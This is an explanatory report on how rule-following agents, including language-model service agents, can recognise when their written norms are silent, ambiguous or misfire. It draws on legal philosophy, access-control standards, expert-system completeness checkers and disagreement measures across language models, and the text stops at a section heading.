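# How an agent can recognize that its explicit norms do not cover a situation

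## What it means for norms to cover a situation

A norm is a rule about what an agent must, may or must not do when stated conditions hold. Traffic codes, hospital protocols, shop returns policies and a company's instructions for its customer service AI all consist of norms. These norms are explicit because somebody has written them down, in prose or in program code. The full set of norms an agent works from is its norm base. The writers of a norm base can't foresee everything, so sooner or later the agent meets a situation for which the norms prescribe no response, several responses, or one that the writers would never have wanted. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, hold that rules can fit every situation exactly only in small, controlled environments. In all other environments, an agent needs some way to recognize that its norms do not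 cover a situation, which is a separate skill from knowing what to do next.

Some agents are rule engines, programs that store each norm as a condition and a result. A case is a situation as somebody has described it to the agent. A rule engine receives the case as filled-in fields, such as a delivery date and a type of goods, tests each condition against them, and returns a verdict of required, permitted or forbidden. The properties that the norms can mention form their vocabulary, and a rule engine cannot take account of anything outside it. A language model receives the policy as ordinary prose together with the customer's message, and can pick up details for which the policy has no term. It may also apply the same policy differently on different days.

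Many working systems mix the two. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) examines two customer-service settings from τ²-bench, a test in which language models act as service staff under a written policy. In the retail setting, the model's software tools contain 32 checks that reject invalid operations. The airline policy includes a warning that the software does not check whether a customer qualifies for cancellation or compensation, so those decisions depend on how the model reads the policy.

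### Coverage and its three failures

Take a shop whose agent handles returns under three norms:

1. Goods in original condition may be returned within 30 days of delivery.
2. Goods not in original condition may not be returned.
3. Perishable goods may not be returned.

A customer wants to return an unopened lamp on day 12. Norm 1 permits the return, and the other two norms don't apply. This is presumably the result the shop intended, since it lets customers change their minds and gives the shop back something it can sell again. The norms cover this case because they give one verdict and that verdict serves their purpose. An agent can often check the first condition from the text alone, but the second requires more than the text because the three norms don't state their purpose. The purpose suggested here is a guess, though an easy one for this shop.

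Now suppose a woman writes that her father has died and asks to return the unopened radio he ordered three weeks ago. The norms deal with the condition of the goods, the date and whether the goods perish, but not with who may make a return or who should get the money. The norms are silent on this case, meaning that none of them gives a verdict on it. Norm 1 could be read as permitting the return whoever asks, since it concerns goods and not persons, but that reading leaves open what the woman needs to know, which is whether the shop will deal with her at all. Silence is easy to overlook because a norm that fits most of a case still produces an answer, and the answer does not show which property the norm left out. A closure rule, a default such as "whatever is not forbidden is permitted", makes silence even harder to notice because it supplies a verdict wherever the norms have none.

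Cao found the same thing in the airline policy. One clause prohibits changes to flights in basic economy, the restricted fare class. The policy permits cancelling a flight and booking another as separate steps, but no clause settles whether a customer may combine them to get much the same effect as a change. Some models took this route and others refused, and Cao regards both choices as defensible.

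In an ambiguous case, by contrast, the norms support more than one verdict. Suppose a courier leaves a parcel with a neighbour on day 1, and the customer collects it on day 8 and sends it back, unopened, on day 35. The verdict depends on when delivery happened, and "delivery" is vague. If it happened on day 1, 34 days have passed and the customer is too late. If it happened on day 8, only 27 days have passed and norm 1 permits the return. Conflicting norms have the same effect. An unopened cheese on day 2 is in original condition, so norm 1 permits its return, but it is also perishable, so norm 3 forbids it.

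Ambiguity of this sort can do a lot of damage without anyone identifying it. The airline policy provides for compensation "after confirming facts and changing or cancelling" a booking. The models in Cao's study mostly took the change or cancellation to be a precondition and withheld the compensation, while the test's answer key was based on the more lenient reading. On the two tasks that depended on this clause, the models matched the answer key in one of twelve runs on one task and none of twelve on the other. The other runs were scored as the models' mistakes, although the policy text supports what they did.

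The last failure is the misfire, in which a norm plainly applies but its verdict defeats the norm's purpose. Suppose a kettle arrives broken. Norm 2 forbids its return because it is not in original condition. The norm presumably exists to stop people from wearing goods out and then asking for their money back, but here it leaves a customer to pay for damage that somebody else did. The wording doesn't reveal the problem, because there is only one verdict and no other norm conflicts with it. Cao's definition of a loophole excludes such cases because it requires that the text support more than one course of action. One of the four tests in Cao's audit comes close to covering them, though. That test checks whether each clause relies on an unstated presupposition, and norm 2 presupposes that goods reach the customer intact.

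### Open texture and exceptions

The trouble with "delivery" is an example of what the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called open texture. In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his book *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart considered a rule that no vehicle may enter a park. A car is clearly a vehicle. Bicycles, aeroplanes and roller skates share only some of a car's features, so the word alone doesn't settle whether the rule covers them. Better drafting can reduce the number of doubtful cases but not eliminate them, because definitions and canons of interpretation also consist of general words. Hart also found a cause beyond language, which is that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts and so have not fully decided what they want. Someone who bans cars for the sake of quiet has not yet settled whether quiet should give way to a child's electric toy car. Courts face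 such questions fairly regularly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* (2002) describes a 1951 English case, *Garner v Burr*, in which a man had put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it down a road, where the law required pneumatic tyres on any "vehicle". The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they thought that a coop is not a vehicle. Although both courts presumably knew what the word means, the appeal court held that the coop was a vehicle because the law aimed to protect road surfaces.

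In his 1958 exchange with Hart, Lon Fuller challenged the cases that Hart thought clear. As Schauer (2008) retells it in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller imagined a group of patriots who want to mount a fully working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is not clear that the rule should keep it out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies at all without asking what the rule is for. If he was right, ambiguity and misfire are harder to distinguish. Someone could argue that "original condition" always meant the condition in which goods reach the customer, in which case norm 1 permits the return of the kettle and norm 2 has no bearing on it. *Closing the Loop* (2026), a paper on AI and formally verified law, mixes up the two failures when it lists war-memorial tanks among the doubtful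 cases of "vehicle", since Fuller meant his truck to challenge a clear case. Keeping them apart helps an agent that has to notice trouble, because readers tend to disagree about doubtful wording, whereas in a misfire they may all agree about the words and still dislike the result.

Lawyers and logicians have also contributed the idea of a defeasible rule, which holds unless an exception arises. Loui (1995), in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism*, finds what may be the first clear statement of the idea in an early essay by Hart. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, Hart pointed out that judges must allow for exceptional circumstances in which a legal principle applies only weakly or not at all. In the defeasible logic of *Stable Normative Explanations* (2023), a defeasible rule yields its conclusion when its premises hold, unless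 contrary evidence blocks it, and a priority ordering determines which of two rules prevails when both could apply. If the shop gives norm 3 priority over norm 1, the conflict about the cheese disappears and the agent refuses the return. The shop can add exceptions to exceptions in the same way, for instance for cheese that arrives already spoiled. But no ordering can supply an exception that nobody has written down. Hart thought that a rule that ends with "unless" and leaves the exceptions unstated is still a rule. For instance, a promise to visit a friend binds even though an emergency with a sick person would excuse breaking it, and no one could list all such excuses beforehand. Norm 2 is a rule of this kind, and the broken kettle is one of its unwritten exceptions.

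### Why noticing comes first

Jones, Wray and Laird (2026), in *Requirements for Aligned, Dynamic Resolution of Conflicts in Operational Constraints*, set out what an agent should do when it faces a conflict among its constraints that nobody anticipated. By constraints they mean laws, procedures, norms and goals alike. Their process has five steps:

1. Recognize that the conflict is novel.
2. Assess what type of conflict it is and how it is built.
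3. Work out which information about the situation might be relevant.
4. Propose courses of action, evaluate them and select one.
5. Carry out the selected course and monitor whether it resolves the conflict.

Jones and colleagues insist that an agent must recognize a conflict before it acts on its existing policy, because otherwise it will keep applying that policy and never get to step 2. The same reasoning applies when norms are silent or misfire. For example, if the shop agent sees nothing odd about the kettle, it refuses it and closes the file.

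They say little about the first step beyond comparing it to out-of-distribution detection, which flags inputs unlike a model's training data. They identify seven types of knowledge that an agent needs, from knowledge of what its available actions can achieve to a sense of how reliable a piece of information is, and assign all seven to steps 2 to 5.

One simulation by Jones and colleagues illustrates this gap. An unmanned ship with urgent orders to return to port learns that a sailor has gone overboard somewhere behind it. It has enough fuel to go back about ten nautical miles and still get home. The researchers gave the ship a policy that weighs the value of a rescue against that of a safe return, and tuned it over 1,000 simulated scenarios until the balance looked good. In some of the runs, the ship turned for home after it had spotted the sailor. This breaks a norm most people hold firmly,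 that you stay once you have seen the person. A policy that never abandons a sailor once spotted performed almost as well. The ship did not detect the problem, since its policy specified an action at every moment. The researchers had to look at the outcomes to see that some of those actions were wrong.

In this report, a detector is any procedure that flags a case as not covered, such as a few lines of code, a statistical model, or a sentence in a prompt that tells a language model to stop when the policy does not settle the case. A detector can be right or wrong both when it flags a case and when it does not.

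| | The norms do not cover the case | The norms cover the case |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags it** | Hit: a member of staff looks at the broken kettle | False alarm: a member of staff looks at the unopened lamp |
| **The detector does not flag it** | Miss: the agent refuses the kettle under norm 2 | Correct pass: the agent accepts the lamp |

Misses are harder to notice than false alarms. A false alarm wastes some time, but whoever handles the case can see at once that the norms settled it. A miss produces an ordinary verdict with an ordinary reason, so in the shop's records it looks exactly like a correct pass. To count misses, someone has to go back through cases in which nothing appeared to go wrong.

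### Noticing a problem and having the authority to depart from the norm

A hit does not entitle the agent to do as it thinks best. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that breaks a speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. The taxi can offer a justification and may expect not to be fined, but the institution that enforces the limit decides whether to grant a waiver. It first works out which norms applied and which of them the taxi breached. It then checks the justification against the evidence and asks whether its enforcement policy allows a waiver. If so, it records a breach with a waiver attached, and the speed limit stays the same. The scheme deals with agents that depart from a norm on purpose, so it assumes the agent has already seen a reason to depart. It would not apply to a taxi that failed to recognize the emergency and kept to the speed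 limit.

In Hart's example of a game without an official scorer, the players keep score themselves by applying the scoring rule. Once the game has a scorer, the players can still work out the score, and may well be right when the scorer is wrong, but only the scorer's ruling counts. An agent that flags a case is often in the position of a player in a game with a scorer.

Norm-writers can also grant the authority in advance. Legislators do this with general clauses, which are deliberately imprecise provisions about good faith or fairness. As *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) explains, these clauses let judges decide on broad principles when a specific rule would produce an unjust result (misfire) or when no specific rule exists (silence). A shop could add a fourth norm under which its agent may accept any return that it would be unreasonable to refuse. The agent would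 then be allowed to take back the kettle, but would do so only if it noticed that something was wrong with refusing.

How much authority an agent needs depends partly on how much time it has. In another of Slavkovik and colleagues' examples, a user orders a robot guide dog forward while a car is running a red light. The robot has no time to refer the matter to anyone, so it needs permission to disobey beforehand. The shop agent has more time. It can hold back the refusal, note that norm 2 would make the customer pay for someone else's damage, and pass the case to a person if the shop has assigned one. Cao remarks that language-model agents lack the institutional context and access to supervisors that human employees use to handle such gaps.

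## How gaps in a rule set are found, and how defaults hide them

Silence is the easiest coverage failure for a program to find when the norms consist of clear conditions. The program lists every combination of those conditions and looks for any without a verdict. The Argentine legal philosophers Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin set out this method in *Normative Systems* (1971). About a decade later, programmers used much the same procedure to check medical software.

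### The table of cases

The method starts from one question, here whether a customer may return some goods, and a list of properties that a case either has or lacks. Alchourrón and Bulygin call each full combination, such as "in time, in original condition, not perishable", an elementary case. Navarro (2006) explains in *Lagunas de conocimiento y lagunas de reconocimiento* that n properties give 2ⁿ elementary cases, and that every actual situation belongs to exactly one of them. He uses this to answer Hart's worry that rule-makers cannot foresee every combination of facts. A legislature only has to settle the classes of events that its own choice of properties creates, so it doesn't have to picture each future event, though it can still settle those classes badly.

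The returns norms use three properties, which gives eight cases.

| In time | Original condition | Perishable | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Permitted (norm 1) |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Conflict: norm 1 permits, norm 3 forbids |
| Yes | No | No | Forbidden (norm 2) |
| Yes | No | Yes | Forbidden (norms 2 and 3) |
| No | Yes | No | None |
| No | Yes | Yes | Forbidden (norm 3) |
| No | No | No | Forbidden (norm 2) |
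| No | No | Yes | Forbidden (norms 2 and 3) |

The shop accepts one kind of return and refuses five. The unopened cheese is in the row with the conflict. An unopened lamp returned on day 40 is in the row without a verdict. Most shop assistants would refuse it and cite norm 1, but norm 1 permits returns for 30 days and doesn't cover what happens afterwards. The refusal depends on an "only" that the reader has added. The parcel left with a neighbour is in the same row if delivery happened on day 1. The shop probably wants to refuse, but it might have left the matter open so that staff could make an exception for a good customer. The text fits either intention.

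In Alchourrón and Bulygin's own example, someone who holds another person's land transfers it to a third party, and the owner wants it back. Rodríguez (1999) reports in *Lagunas axiológicas y relevancia normativa* that the Argentine Civil Code made the owner's right to recover the land depend on whether the person transferring it acted in good faith, whether the recipient did, and whether the recipient paid. The code had provisions for various combinations of these conditions but none for the case in which both acted in good faith and the recipient paid. That case is not unusual, and a draft civil code by the jurist Freitas had dealt with it expressly.

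### Four kinds of gap

Alchourrón and Bulygin distinguished four of the problems that lawyers call a "gap". The lamp on day 40 is a normative gap, because the properties the rule-makers chose define the case but no norm assigns it a verdict. This is the kind of gap that a program can detect from the norms alone.

The broken kettle is an axiological gap, meaning that the norms give a verdict but ignore a property that ought to make a difference. Rodríguez's account shows why a program can find a normative gap but not an axiological one. A property makes a difference within a set of norms if changing that property alone changes the verdict, which anyone can see from the table. Condition affects the verdict for non-perishable goods returned in time, for example, but lateness doesn't affect it for damaged goods. Whether a property *ought* to make a difference is a value judgement, which the table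 doesn't contain.

Courts sometimes present an axiological gap as a normative one. Alchourrón and Bulygin's example is a German case of 1927, in which a doctor had performed an abortion to save a woman whose pregnancy had made her suicidal. The penal code punished abortion without distinctions. The court held that the code had a gap and acquitted the doctor by stretching an article on necessity that covered only danger to the person acting or to a relative. Alchourrón and Bulygin argue that the code clearly settled the case, but the court thought the result unjust.

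Axiological gaps match misfires fairly closely, but not exactly. If a shop considered kettles that arrive broken and decided to refuse them anyway, it has a harsh norm but no gap, because it took the property into account. Rodríguez adds that people who claim to have found an axiological gap may be measuring the norms against the rule-makers' values or against their own. A law of Bologna punished anyone who shed blood in the streets, and Pufendorf, an early modern jurist, held that it did not extend to a surgeon who opened the vein of a man who had collapsed there. His reading looks like an honest reconstruction of the lawmakers' values. But the claim that lawmakers would have decided differently had they thought of a case is very hard to prove, so it can also hide the interpreter's own preferences.

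The other two kinds of gap arise when someone tries to place an actual situation in the table. In a gap of knowledge, facts are missing. If the courier lost the delivery record, nobody can say whether the return is in time, although the norms would give a verdict once the date was known. In a gap of recognition, everyone knows the facts but the wording is ambiguous, because a term such as "delivery" is vague for the parcel left with a neighbour. Alchourrón and Bulygin treat conflicts such as the one over the cheese, which leave an agent with two verdicts, as failures of consistency, not as gaps.

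Navarro doubts that gaps of knowledge and gaps of recognition are different. Alchourrón and Bulygin hold that a complete set of norms settles every individual case, even one on the blurred edge of a concept, and that people just fail to see how. On this view, vagueness is ignorance of where a concept's boundary lies, and Navarro sees no reason to treat it differently from ignorance of a date. He may be right philosophically, but an agent needs to ask different people different questions in the two cases. The customer may know the missing date, but only the shop can decide what "delivery" means.

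### How closure rules fill a gap

The best-known closure rule is the principle that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. The legal theorist Hans Kelsen held that this principle is a truth of logic and that legal systems therefore have no gaps. Rodríguez writes that Alchourrón and Bulygin showed that the argument depends on an ambiguity in "permitted".

The philosopher G. H. von Wright had already distinguished weak from strong permission in *Norm and Action* (1963). As Ogleznev puts it, an act is weakly permitted if no norm prohibits it, and strongly permitted only if a norm expressly allows it. The customer has strong permission to return the lamp on day 12, under norm 1, but only weak permission on day 40.

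If "permitted" means weakly permitted, Kelsen's principle is true of every set of norms, but only because it amounts to the statement that what is not forbidden is not forbidden, so it doesn't settle the case of the lamp. If the word means strongly permitted, the principle means that the norms contain a permission for everything they do not forbid. That is true of some sets of norms, but not of the shop's. The shop could make it true by adopting the principle as a fourth norm, but logic doesn't require that decision. The two senses are easy to confuse because they coincide wherever norms are complete and free of conflict, which is how people tend to imagine them.

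A shop that adopted the principle would have to take back an unopened lamp on day 400. Under the opposite default, that whatever is not permitted is forbidden, the shop would refuse the lamp on day 31. Both defaults produce a verdict in the row that had none, and the three written norms give no reason to prefer either. Neither default affects the cheese, which already has two verdicts, or the kettle, which already has one.

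Computer systems often have such a default built in. Under the closed-world assumption, a program treats any statement that it cannot derive from its data as false. People reason the same way when they see no 3.15 train in a timetable and conclude that none runs, which is sensible if the timetable is complete. Many logic programs apply the assumption through negation by failure, in which the program tries to prove a statement and treats it as false if the proof fails. *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* (Preece and Shinghal, 1994) quotes a rule of this type from DISPLAN, a system that the UK health service used to plan patients' care. Under this rule, a patient needs extra support with a problem if the family cannot help and no service is already helping. The program concludes that no service is helping if it finds none on its list.

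The closed-world assumption can hide missing facts as well as missing norms. Suppose the shop's database has a field for perishable goods and nobody filled it in for a box of chocolates. A program that reads the blank as "not perishable" accepts the box under norm 1. The log then shows an ordinary application of a written norm, with no trace of the gap of knowledge.

Security engineers favour a cautious default called default deny, in which a request fails unless some rule allows it. This is sensible because people can usually fix a wrongful refusal by asking again, but may never be able to undo a leak. However, default deny was not designed to detect gaps in the rules. The person refused can't tell whether a rule forbids the request or no rule mentions it, unless the program records the difference.

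*ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) applies a rule engine of this sort to language models. Its explicit rules deny an AI agent the use of a tool in certain cases, for example when the tool can both run system commands and reach the network. The researchers tested the rules on 20 scenarios, some involving a single action and others a sequence of actions that were harmless individually but dangerous together, such as reading private data and then contacting an outside server. With the full set of rules, the program classified all 20 correctly. When the researchers removed the rules about combinations and about tools that do more than they declare, performance fell substantially because the remaining rules no longer covered some of the dangers.

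An agent can keep its default and still notice the gap, but it has to check whether any written norm yields a verdict before it consults the default, and record which of the two decided the case. In a rule engine this takes a few lines of code. For an agent that works from a policy in prose, the nearest equivalent is to search for a relevant norm and find none.

### Whether a closed system has gaps at all

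Some philosophers would reply that after closure there is nothing left to notice. In the most discussed version of this view, the legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the law conclusively permits any act it provides no conclusive reason against. On this account the law addresses every case, though Raz accepted that vague terms leave some cases unsettled. Alchourrón and Bulygin hold nearly the reverse. They think a set of norms can fail to address some cases but need not, and that a set that addresses every case also settles the vague ones, even if nobody can tell how.

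Navarro thinks Raz rules out gaps by definition. For Raz, a gap would be a case in which the law neither provides a conclusive reason against an act nor fails to provide one. That description contradicts itself, so no such case can exist, but a lawyer who finds no rule for her client still has her problem. Bulygin (2002) likewise accuses Raz of begging the question. He thinks that whether a given legal system is complete is an empirical question that logic alone cannot settle.

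Ruiz Manero and Bayón, whom Barca (2020) discusses in *Mind the (legal) gap*, still defend the principle. They accept that the original argument for it failed but maintain that, suitably reinterpreted, it expresses a true and widely shared belief. Moniz Lopes (2017) rejects closure by logic, then considers the suggestion that it makes no practical difference to people whether the law permits their act or merely fails to forbid it.

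That suggestion is plausible for the person who acts. The customer with the lamp wants her money and doesn't care what sort of permission she has. The suggestion is much less plausible for an agent deciding whether to ask somebody. A strong permission, unlike a weak one, is evidence that the rule-maker considered this kind of case and was content with the result, so the agent has a reason to treat the two differently even if Raz is right about the law. That reason disappears if the shop has deliberately adopted a default and knows roughly what falls under it, because the default then reflects a decision.

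### A standard that can return "not applicable"

Access-control systems decide who may open which file or use which service. XACML is a language for writing such rules, and its current text is *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the standards body OASIS. Besides Permit and Deny, a program using XACML can return NotApplicable when no rule matches the request, and Indeterminate when it cannot evaluate a rule, for instance because data is missing. NotApplicable corresponds to silence in the rules, and Indeterminate to missing facts. OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* also lists finer values such as Indeterminate{P}, which marks a rule that would have produced Permit if the program could have evaluated it.

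A real request is usually checked against several rules, and a combining algorithm merges their results into one decision. The policy's author chooses the algorithm, which determines whether the final decision can still be NotApplicable or Indeterminate. The table below shows what each algorithm decides for three returns: the lamp on day 40, the cheese on day 2, and an unopened lamp whose delivery date is missing.

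| Combining algorithm | Lamp on day 40 | Cheese on day 2 | Lamp, date missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | NotApplicable | Deny | Indeterminate |
| Permit-overrides | NotApplicable | Permit | Indeterminate |
| First-applicable (norms in order 1, 2, 3) | NotApplicable | Permit | Indeterminate |
| Only-one-applicable (each norm as a separate policy) | NotApplicable | Indeterminate | Indeterminate |
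| Deny-unless-permit | Deny | Permit | Deny |
| Permit-unless-deny | Permit | Deny | Permit |

Deny-unless-permit and permit-unless-deny erase both signals. They are closure rules written as algorithms so that the system always returns yes or no. The other four still show when no rule applies, but they handle conflict less well. Only-one-applicable is the only one that reports the clash over the cheese. The rest settle it by a priority that the policy's author may have chosen for different cases.

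Deny-overrides also discards some Indeterminate results without harm. If the date is missing for a cheese, norm 3 forbids the return regardless of the date, so the decision is Deny and nobody needs to look for the courier's record. Permit-overrides returns Indeterminate for the same cheese, because a recent enough date would have led to Permit.

Ramli, Nielson and Nielson point out in *The Logic of XACML* that the standard defines all this in English prose, which leads to misreadings, and they supply a formal version. Even with a precise definition, NotApplicable is lost after the system returns its decision if the program that controls the door treats everything other than Permit as a refusal.

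### Automated completeness checks

The builders of expert systems, programs that apply a specialist's knowledge as rules, wanted to find gaps before users did. *Completeness and Consistency in a Rule-Based System*, a chapter by Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe based on their 1982 article, describes a checker for ONCOCIN, a program that advised doctors at Stanford's cancer clinic on experimental treatments. The checker groups rules that decide the same thing in the same context, such as the dose of one drug in one course of chemotherapy. For each group, it builds a table of the possible combinations of the properties that the rules mention, and marks the combinations that no rule covers.

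In Suwa and colleagues' worked example, the rules set the dose of the drug Cytoxan according to whether the patient's blood counts are good enough for a full dose, whether this is the first cycle of chemotherapy, and whether it is the first cycle after significant radiation. Two of the eight combinations of these conditions have no rule, and both concern patients whose blood counts call for a lower dose. In another combination, two rules conflict. The checker drafts each missing rule and leaves the dose blank for the specialist to fill in. Suwa and colleagues report that periodic runs of the checker turned up rules their cancer specialist had overlooked.

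A default hides gaps here too. One of the Cytoxan rules sets the dose by default whenever blood counts are good and no other rule succeeds. This rule covers all four combinations with good blood counts, so the checker can't report a missing rule for any of them, even one that no doctor has ever considered.

Some apparent gaps are not gaps. A table built from every combination includes pregnant men and alcoholic infants, so Suwa and colleagues let the specialist dismiss rows that make no sense. Preece and Shinghal ran their checker, COVER, on five working or demonstration systems, which ranged from fault diagnosis for NASA to product selection for 3M. In a Bell Canada system, COVER reported a missing rule for when a fuse has not blown and replacing it has had a certain result, but no technician replaces a fuse that hasn't blown. In other reported cases, the designers had left out the rule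 on purpose because the right response was to do nothing. Preece and Shinghal conclude that reports of missing rules are among the least reliable signs of a real error, although the five systems had plenty of real errors even after their developers had tested and delivered them.

#### The size of the table

Each additional yes-or-no property doubles the number of rows in the table. Ten properties give 1,024 rows, twenty give over a million, and thirty give over a billion. Rules that feed into other rules add to the work, because a checker has to trace every chain of inference from the inputs to a final verdict.

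This limit has been less severe in practice. Suwa and colleagues kept their tables small by checking each group of rules separately. COVER can restrict its search to properties that occur together in some rule or chain, at the risk of missing a gap that involves an unusual combination. Preece and Shinghal found that the full search took minutes on most of the five systems, because chains of rules in real systems tend to be short, but hours on one.

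#### The limit of the vocabulary

The other limit is that the table's columns come from the norms, and more computing power does not change that. ONCOCIN's checker takes its columns from the properties that the rules already mention, and for one numerical property it distinguishes only "1" and "other" because no rule names any other value. The shop's table has no column for who broke the kettle, so the kettle falls in the row for goods that are returned in time, not in original condition and not perishable. Norm 2 gives a verdict for that row, so the check counts it as complete. The dead man's radio likewise falls in the top row, where goods are accepted, because no column records who brings them back.

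Adding the missing column doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the shop adds "arrived broken", and the table grows to sixteen rows. Four of the new rows describe goods that arrived broken yet are in original condition, which is impossible on a plain reading. The two rows that matter are for damaged, non-perishable goods returned in time. In one, the goods arrived broken, and in the other, the customer broke them. Norm 2 forbids both returns. As Navarro describes, a verdict for a broad class carries over to every narrower class within it, so the extra property changes no outcome and opens no gap. But the new column puts the two rows next to each other, where a person may see that they share a verdict and object.

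One simple check in COVER goes slightly beyond the norms by flagging unused inputs, which are items of information that the system collects but no rule consults. If the shop's returns form has a tick-box for "arrived damaged" and the three norms ignore it, the check reports the box, and somebody may ask why the shop collects the information. Preece and Shinghal rate simple checks like this as the most useful of all, because they take little effort and usually point to an actual mistake. If the form has no such box, the damage in transit appears only in the customer's own message, which a completeness check does not receive.

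## Using disagreement to find where the wording does not settle a case

A completeness check cannot reveal that a word like "delivery" is vague. The shop's table has a column for whether the goods came back in time, and the check assumes that somebody can put a yes or a no in it. For the parcel left with a neighbour, two sensible people may give different answers. An agent, or the shop itself, can go looking for that difference:

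1. Write the case down once, with all the known facts. If one interpreter knew that the customer collected the parcel on day 8 and another did not, their disagreement would only show that a fact was missing.
2. Give every interpreter the same norms and the same case, separately, so that nobody copies.
3. Ask each one to choose from a fixed list: permitted, forbidden, or "the norms do not say".
4. Count the verdicts and measure how widely they spread.
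5. Flag the case if the spread exceeds a threshold chosen beforehand.

The interpreters can be people, different language models, or one language model that answers several times, since such a model usually picks its words with some randomness. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) turn one model into twelve interpreters by instructing it to follow a different strategy each time. Most of the strategies are borrowed from the way lawyers read statutes. One is to read the text narrowly, and another is to read it broadly in light of its purpose.

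### Measuring the spread

He and colleagues measure disagreement with Shannon entropy. If p(v) is the share of interpreters who chose verdict v, the entropy is

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

where the sum runs over every verdict that somebody chose. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Suppose ten interpreters consider the parcel that came back on day 35. Six count from day 1, when the neighbour took it in, and refuse the return. Four count from day 8 and accept it. The entropy is −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4), which is 0.44 + 0.53, or 0.97 bits. A five-to-five split gives exactly 1 bit, the most that two verdicts can produce, and a unanimous vote gives 0. (Semantic entropy applies the same formula to a model's free-text answers, grouped by meaning.)

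The scale is steep at the bottom. A single dissenter among ten gives 0.47 bits, which is enough to exceed a threshold of 0.4 but not 0.5. Small panels can also miss minority readings by chance. If one reader in ten would accept the parcel, a panel of five will unanimously refuse it about 59% of the time.

Entropy is calculated from verdicts, so an ambiguous word raises it only when different readings lead to different verdicts. If the parcel comes back on day 20, it is on time under either reading of "delivery", and on day 50 it is late under either. The ambiguity changes the verdict only from day 32 to day 38. This suits an agent with a customer waiting, because the agent can ignore a vague word that doesn't affect the current case. It is less useful to a shop that wants to repair its policy, because the shop has to test many different dates to find the ambiguity.

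Low entropy does not always mean that the norms settle a case. If all ten interpreters answer that the norms do not cover who may return the dead man's radio, the entropy is 0, just as it is for the unopened lamp on day 12. So a detector has to check which verdict got the most votes as well as how much the interpreters disagreed.

### Whether a split comes from the wording

He and colleagues tried the method on 56 rules adapted from Claude's constitution, a list of principles that the AI company Anthropic published for its language model. Five freely available models judged whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those rules, one of which requires a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one model dissented in more than 85% of them.

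These figures show that the models disagree, but not that the wording causes the disagreement. In a second experiment, He and colleagues took the five rules that most divided their twelve interpreters and had a small model rewrite them repeatedly, keeping the versions that reduced the entropy. Average entropy fell from 0.413 for the rule that a reply must "minimize overall threats to humanity" to 0.033 for its replacement, that a reply must "prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity". Entropy for the other four rules also fell below 0.1. The same interpreters applied both versions to the same 5,000 test conversations, which had not been used in the rewriting. It is hard to see what else but the change in wording could have caused the drop.

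A rule that produces less disagreement isn't necessarily a better rule, though. In one revision, a rule that a reply must "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery became a rule that it must not "promote or condone" them. Most replies have nothing to do with torture. People easily agree that a soup recipe does not promote it, but they could argue about whether the recipe opposes it. The second rule is clearer partly because it demands less. Most of the seven people who compared the old and new rules saw no substantial change of meaning in the versions finally selected, but He and colleagues concede that their procedure doesn't guarantee a rule that matches what the rule-maker intended. The shop could likewise remove the ambiguity in its rule by defining delivery as the moment when the courier hands the parcel to anyone. Every interpreter would then refuse the return on day 35, even though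 the customer had the goods for 27 days and might reasonably feel cheated.

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for disagreement on a much larger scale. They started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write a user request for each pair that made it hard to serve both values. In one request, a user who meets the board in 30 minutes asks for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs. They added versions of each request that leaned towards one value or the other, for a total of over 410,000 requests.

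Zhang and colleagues compared how twelve models from four companies answered the requests, rather than asking them for verdicts on any norm. For each request, another model wrote a scale from 0, for answers that strongly oppose a value, to 6, for answers that strongly favour it. The disagreement score is the standard deviation of the models' positions on that scale, for whichever of the two values divides them more. Zhang and colleagues count a score of 1.5 or above as high, which means that at least two models were three or more points apart.

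Zhang and colleagues then checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the specification that OpenAI publishes for its models' behaviour. Three judge models from different companies read the specification and marked each answer as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the majority decided. The researchers looked for requests on which all five answers failed. They reasoned that if five models give widely different answers, at least one ought to be acceptable, and if none is, it may be impossible to satisfy the specification. All five failed on 1.1% of a random sample of requests, compared with 5.1% of requests where the models disagreed strongly. Among the disputed requests, the rate rose from 0.7% where the models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most.

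Some of these cases are real contradictions. The specification requires models to assume that users mean well and also to stay away from dangerous information, so a model violates it whichever way it answers a request for such information that could come from a legitimate researcher. But the relative increase in failures is more impressive than the absolute rate. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one of them complied in about nine requests out of ten. Language models reading the same text also did the counting, and they included answers they found ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues confirmed the link to faulty wording by reading examples, without having people count the faults independently. A high disagreement score is therefore useful to specification writers mainly as a guide to where to look for faults.

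The judges disagreed too. Over 5,000 answers, their Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of the answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. In one case, a user wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the reply supplied one. o3 passed it because it contained nothing false, but Claude 4 Sonnet thought that leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attribute most of them to different readings of the specification, not to carelessness. If so, the judges' disagreements show which principle needs a clearer definition.

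### Reading the text first

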